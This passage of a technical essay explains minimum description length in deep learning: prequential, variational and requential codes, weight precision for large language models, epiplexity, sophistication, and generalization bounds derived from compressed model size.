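where θ stands for the weights, L(θ) is their length in some code for weights, and Q is the probability that the network with those weights gives to all the labels together.

With a prequential code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree in advance on a network design, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first few labels at 3.32 bits each. Both train the same network on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until Bob has the full set. He can then train on it and get exactly Alice's network. The total code length is the bits for the first labels plus the network's log-loss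 on each later block, measured before it trains on that block.

### How much the code mattered in 2018

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared codes on these digits, a dataset called MNIST, and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes. Their figures cover the model and the labels together, except that the two-part figures count only the weights and are therefore lower bounds:

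| Code | MNIST, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
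| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The random-subspace code describes a network using only a few trained numbers, 290 for MNIST, which a fixed random rule turns into a full set of weights. At 32 bits each, these numbers take 9,280 bits. The variational code describes each weight only as precisely as is necessary for the predictions.

The rows differ in network as well as code, but the effect of the code is clear even for a single network. The best prequential result for CIFAR-10 came from a standard convolutional network with millions of weights. At 32 bits each, just one million weights would take 32 million bits, about 700 times the length of the whole prequential code.

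Classical theory gave no reason to expect such a gap. Under strong assumptions, two-part and prequential codes both approach a length of nH + (d/2) log n, where n is the number of labels, H is the unavoidable uncertainty per label, and d is the number of parameters. The second term arises because n labels determine each parameter to a precision of about 1/√n, and writing a number that precisely takes ½ log n bits. With a million parameters and 50,000 labels, this term is 7.8 million bits, or 47 times the number needed to send the labels without a model. Blier and Ollivier note that deep networks usually satisfy none of the theory's assumptions, one of which is that different parameter settings give different predictions.

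A short prequential code requires fast learning. At 3.32 bits per label, 4,100 bits would encode only about 1,235 of the 60,000 MNIST labels, so the network must predict well after seeing roughly a thousand. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed fewer bits per label than guessing after 1,000 images, but it took 5,000 images to offset the extra bits it had used on the earliest labels.

These totals leave out the program that builds and trains the network. The 4,100 bits for MNIST are about 513 bytes, and a training program written without ready-made libraries would probably be longer. But the saving over sending the labels with no model is about 195,000 bits, or 24 kilobytes, so the network would still compress the labels if the total included a training program of a few kilobytes.

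### Seven billion weights

For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the constants are negligible but the code for the weights isn't:

| Item | Bits | Share of the 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits each | 112 billion | 100% |
| Marker for the length of the file | 73 | 0.00000007% |
| Decoder of a million bits | 1 million | 0.0009% |
| Weights at 4 bits each | 28 billion | 25% |

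The marker uses the code from the first section, which writes the length in binary and the number of binary digits in unary. A decoder of a million bits would be far longer than any interpreter measured earlier, but only about a hundred-thousandth of the total. Coding the weights at 4 bits instead of 16 saves 12 bits per parameter, or 84 billion bits for this model. The saving grows with the number of parameters, so no constant bounds it.

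This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which compares the shortest programs for the same string. Storing the weights at 16 bits and at 4 bits produces different strings, because rounding the weights slightly changes the network. The description length therefore depends on how closely the decoded network has to match the original.

A two-part code adds the bits that describe the weights to the bits that describe the data given those weights, so its total length can be used to compare precisions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that any code for the weights has to round them to some precision, which affects the balance between the two parts. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, or 140 billion in all. Rounding its weights from 16 bits to 4 saves 84 billion bits,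 so it shortens the total as long as the loss rises by less than 84/140, or 0.6 bits per token. Going from 4 bits to 3 saves only another 7 billion bits, so it shortens the total only if the loss rises by less than 0.05 bits per token. According to Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, the best rounding methods reach 4 bits or fewer with a minor loss in performance.

### Separating the model from its data

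A prequential code does not require choosing a precision for the weights, but it encodes the training data exactly. If each token of text had 3 bits of unpredictability that no model could remove, 140 billion tokens would take at least 420 billion bits, nearly four times the size of the 16-bit weights. Most of those bits would describe the particular text the model was trained on rather than what it learned.

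The usual correction subtracts the length of the same data as encoded by the final model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the remainder as the area between the training curve and its final loss. This area is small when the model learns the data quickly or not at all, and large when it improves slowly and steadily.

It is less clear whether this area measures the length of the model. Every bit of a prequential code encodes data, and subtracting two code lengths doesn't produce a code for the weights, so Qiu and colleagues call the method a heuristic. Yang and colleagues call the difference the regret. They prove that the expected regret is an upper bound on one kind of description length when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. The bound assumes a code that is tailored to the networks the training procedure tends to produce and that nobody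 could write out in practice. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret tracked the gap between training and test performance, with correlations above 0.9. The theorem doesn't cover a language model that sees each text once, because such a model doesn't fit its data almost perfectly.

Requential coding, the method of Qiu and colleagues, gives a real code for a language model. The sender and receiver hold identical copies of a partly trained "student" and the same random number generator, so both can produce the same numbered list of samples from the student. Only the sender has a "teacher", a model trained on real data. The sender chooses a sample from the list so that the choices follow the teacher's probabilities, then transmits that sample's number. Both sides train the student on the sample and repeat the process. The receiver ends up with the trained student without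 seeing the teacher or the real data.

If the student and teacher differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of D bits on a step, the expected message takes at most D + 2 log(1 + D) + 5.21 bits. The extra terms pay for writing the sample's number in a self-delimiting code. Their importance depends on how much text each step covers, as this example shows for an invented divergence of 0.05 bits per token:

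| Text sent per step | D in bits | Extra bits, at most | Extra as a share of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.05 | 5.35 | 10,700% |
| 400 tokens | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 1 million tokens | 50,000 | 36 | 0.07% |

Large steps make the overhead negligible but take far too long to encode, because the sender has to consider about 2^D samples, or about a million for the middle row and 2^50,000 for the last. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the code's length without producing the code. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they find a rate near one bit per parameter, which would be about 7 billion bits for the model above.

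Their results also show that description length need not increase with the number of parameters. As models grew a hundredfold in size, the code needed to reach a fixed loss became shorter. Combining up to eight networks of 77 million parameters into an ensemble also shortened it. One reason is that larger models learn more from each sample. Another is that the receiver does more computation, which description length doesn't count.

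### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use such codes to measure how much structure a dataset contains for an observer with limited computing power. They consider all programs that can draw samples and calculate probabilities within a time limit T. Among these, they take the program P that minimises

length of P + expected length of the data when encoded with P.

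The length of this best program is the data's epiplexity. The expected length of the encoded data is its time-bounded entropy, the part that looks like noise to this observer.

Fair coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can give every outcome the same probability. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom generator. A short program with a 256-bit seed can print a billion such bits, so their Kolmogorov complexity is small, but an observer who can't recover the seed in time has to treat them as a billion bits of noise.

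Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate the program's length either from the area between the loss curve and the final loss or by requential coding. The time limit covers training the network and running it on the data, and they vary the network's size and the amount of training to find the shortest total description. The area method typically gives estimates several times larger than requential coding, but the two usually rank datasets similarly, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than any single value.

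One experiment used three elementary cellular automata, the rows of cells that Delahaye and Zenil also studied. Networks had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps. The three update rules are about equally short, but their outputs differed greatly:

| Rule | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | Low | The network soon predicted almost perfectly |
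| 30 | Low | High | The network made no progress |
| 54 | High | Medium | The network kept improving |

A network with limited computing power may learn more than the rule that generated its data. A short program can simulate rule 54, but it must run for many steps. Networks that had to predict the final state directly seemed to learn a growing collection of patterns and collisions, and their epiplexity rose with computing power. Above some threshold of computing power, networks that worked through the intermediate states did better, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped.

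The data's format also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. Both formats contain the same information, so their K differs by at most a constant. But predicting moves from a final position is harder, and with enough computing power the position-first format had higher epiplexity. Networks trained on that format were also clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead, and about as good at chess puzzles.

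Text had the most epiplexity in a comparison with chess games and small images that used models of up to 160 million parameters. The images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was noise, such as exact pixel values. In a separate estimate for a trillion tokens, encoding images as learned visual tokens greatly raised their epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues suggest that high epiplexity may explain why training on text transfers so well to other tasks, but they stress that the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to a given task.

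Epiplexity depends on the reference machine, and a small change in program length can change it a lot. Suppose one program takes 1,000 bits and encodes the data in another 9,000, while a second program takes 6,000 bits and encodes the data in 3,990. The second has the shorter total, by ten bits, so the epiplexity is 6,000. On a machine where the first program is 20 bits shorter, the first has the shorter total and the epiplexity is 980. The shortest total has changed by only ten bits, but about 5,000 bits that counted as structure now count as noise. Nobody knows how often real datasets have programs with such different lengths and such similar totals.

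### Sophistication and its tolerance

An older measure, sophistication, separates structure from noise for an observer with no time limit. A two-part description of a string x consists of a program p and data d that p turns into x. The program must halt on every input, and the two parts together may be at most c bits longer than the shortest description of x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that meets these conditions. The tolerance c is necessary because a two-part description is usually slightly longer than the best single program.

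Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, show that a string's sophistication can depend almost entirely on the tolerance c. They prove that there is a constant e such that, for every large enough c, raising the tolerance from c to c + e log c lowers the sophistication of infinitely many strings by at least three quarters of their length. This increase doesn't depend on the string's length. For such a string of a billion bits, raising the tolerance by perhaps a few dozen bits removes at least 750 million bits of apparent structure.

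The strings in the proof are almost random. Each has a program slightly shorter than a nearly literal copy, but a two-part description needs a huge model to achieve this saving. The lower tolerance requires the saving, so the sophistication is high. The higher tolerance allows a much simpler model that mostly copies the string.

Changing the reference machine can have the same effect as changing the tolerance, since it alters the length of the shortest description by up to a constant. A constant overhead in K can therefore change sophistication by an amount proportional to the length of the string. Epiplexity has no tolerance to choose, because it uses the single best program, but it can still be unstable, as the example with two close rivals shows.

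### Training for short descriptions

If short descriptions generalise well, one could train networks to minimise description length directly. The result would depend on the code used for the weights, because a code shortens the description only for regularities it can express. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) look for codes that capture every regularity when applied to Transformers, the design behind most language models.

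Here, a family of codes is called asymptotically optimal if, for any dataset and any limits on time and memory, the best Transformer of the corresponding size has a total code length at most a constant longer than the shortest two-part description of the data that uses a program within those limits. The program's length is measured on a universal machine, and the constant may not depend on the data or the limits.

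Shaw and colleagues prove that such codes exist by building a Transformer that simulates a Turing machine. The program is stored in extra tokens before the input, and the remaining weights act as an interpreter. The code uses one bit for each bit of the program, and the interpreter adds only a constant number of bits.

They acknowledge that real models and datasets are finite, and give no value for the constant. If it were a million bits, the guarantee would be useless for a dataset with fewer than a million yes-or-no labels, because sending those labels without a model would take fewer bits. The guarantee also covers only the best possible set of weights, which training may not find.

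Their experiment tested this last point on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They used a variational code that is asymptotically optimal and that standard training methods can minimise. They also set one network's weights by hand to a solution that works at any length:

| Starting weights | Training objective | Model length, bits | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
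|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit the data | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Shortest description | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Shortest description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the general solution, whose description is about 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights never came near it. The code saves bits when weights cluster around a few shared values, but in a simpler test, training merged these clusters into one, which suggests one cause of the failure. In this experiment, finding good weights was a much bigger obstacle than any constant in the theorem.

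More conventional codes can come close to the ideal. If the program takes z bits and the network has room for R bits, a code that rounds the weights, reuses them across layers and adjusts the length of the program's row of tokens needs about z + log R bits, plus a constant. The log R term is for recording the row's length, which adds about 20 bits for a 1,000-bit program in a network with room for a million. Without the adjustable length, the description grows in proportion to R, so the same program could take a million bits or more.

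### Guarantees from compressed size

A short description can also guarantee that a model will do well on new data. Suppose we fix a code before seeing m independent training examples, and the trained model takes C bits in it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's expected loss on new examples exceeds its average training loss by at most

Δ × √( ((C + 2 log C) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ),

where Δ is the range of possible losses. The guarantee works because few models have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the training data well by luck.

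Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) derive this form from the universal prior in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. The term 2 log C counts the bits needed to mark where the description ends. For a model compressed to a million bits, it adds 40 bits, too few to visibly affect the bound. With 8 million documents and δ = 5%, such a model's error rate on new documents could exceed its training error by at most 21 percentage points. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, the formula gives 3,500 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

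Moving from the universal prior to an actual code adds the length of a decoder. Using the code itself as the prior avoids this constant, since the guarantee holds for any prior fixed in advance. Someone who instead tries 1,000 codes and keeps the best has to add about ten bits to record which one it was.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces these guarantees from image classifiers in 2019 to language models. Lotfi and colleagues had to solve two further problems for text. Log-loss has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing. They also needed extreme compression, so they trained a small set of numbers that a fixed random rule expands into changes to the network's weights. Their guarantees were the first for language models to beat random guessing, and they covered models with over 800 million parameters.

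In 2025, Marc Finzi and others published a stronger guarantee that counts tokens instead of documents. For a model of L bits trained on D tokens, let q be about L × ln 2 / D. The guaranteed loss exceeds the training loss by at least q × ln V + √(2q) nats, where V is the size of the vocabulary, plus a term for how much the loss varies. For the 7-billion-parameter model, with 140 billion training tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, the code for the weights makes an enormous difference:

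| Bits per weight | L in bits | Smallest possible penalty, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 112 billion | 10.2 |
| 4 | 28 billion | 2.9 |
| 1 | 7 billion | 0.9 |

At one bit per weight, a million-bit decoder adds about one ten-thousandth of a bit to the penalty, and a 100-bit length marker adds about one hundred-millionth of a bit.

Qiu and colleagues used requential coding to improve on the previous best guarantees, which used 4-bit weights, for models of up to about a billion parameters. Their guarantees are stronger than those from an idealised 4-bit code that loses no accuracy, and they get tighter as models grow because the code length per parameter falls. The guarantees apply to the student, which learned from the teacher's samples, and not to the teacher. When models trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the code grew faster, and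 the guarantee was best after about one pass through the data.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the features active inside the network instead of coding the weights. With 200,000 calibration samples, it guarantees a loss of at most 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, against 15.62 for random guessing, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, against 17.97. With 32,000 samples, the guarantee for GPT-2 Small is worse than random guessing.

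All these guarantees concern the average loss on data like the training data. Like the universal predictors of Li and Teng, a network can have a low average loss and still fail completely on rare inputs, however efficiently its weights are encoded.
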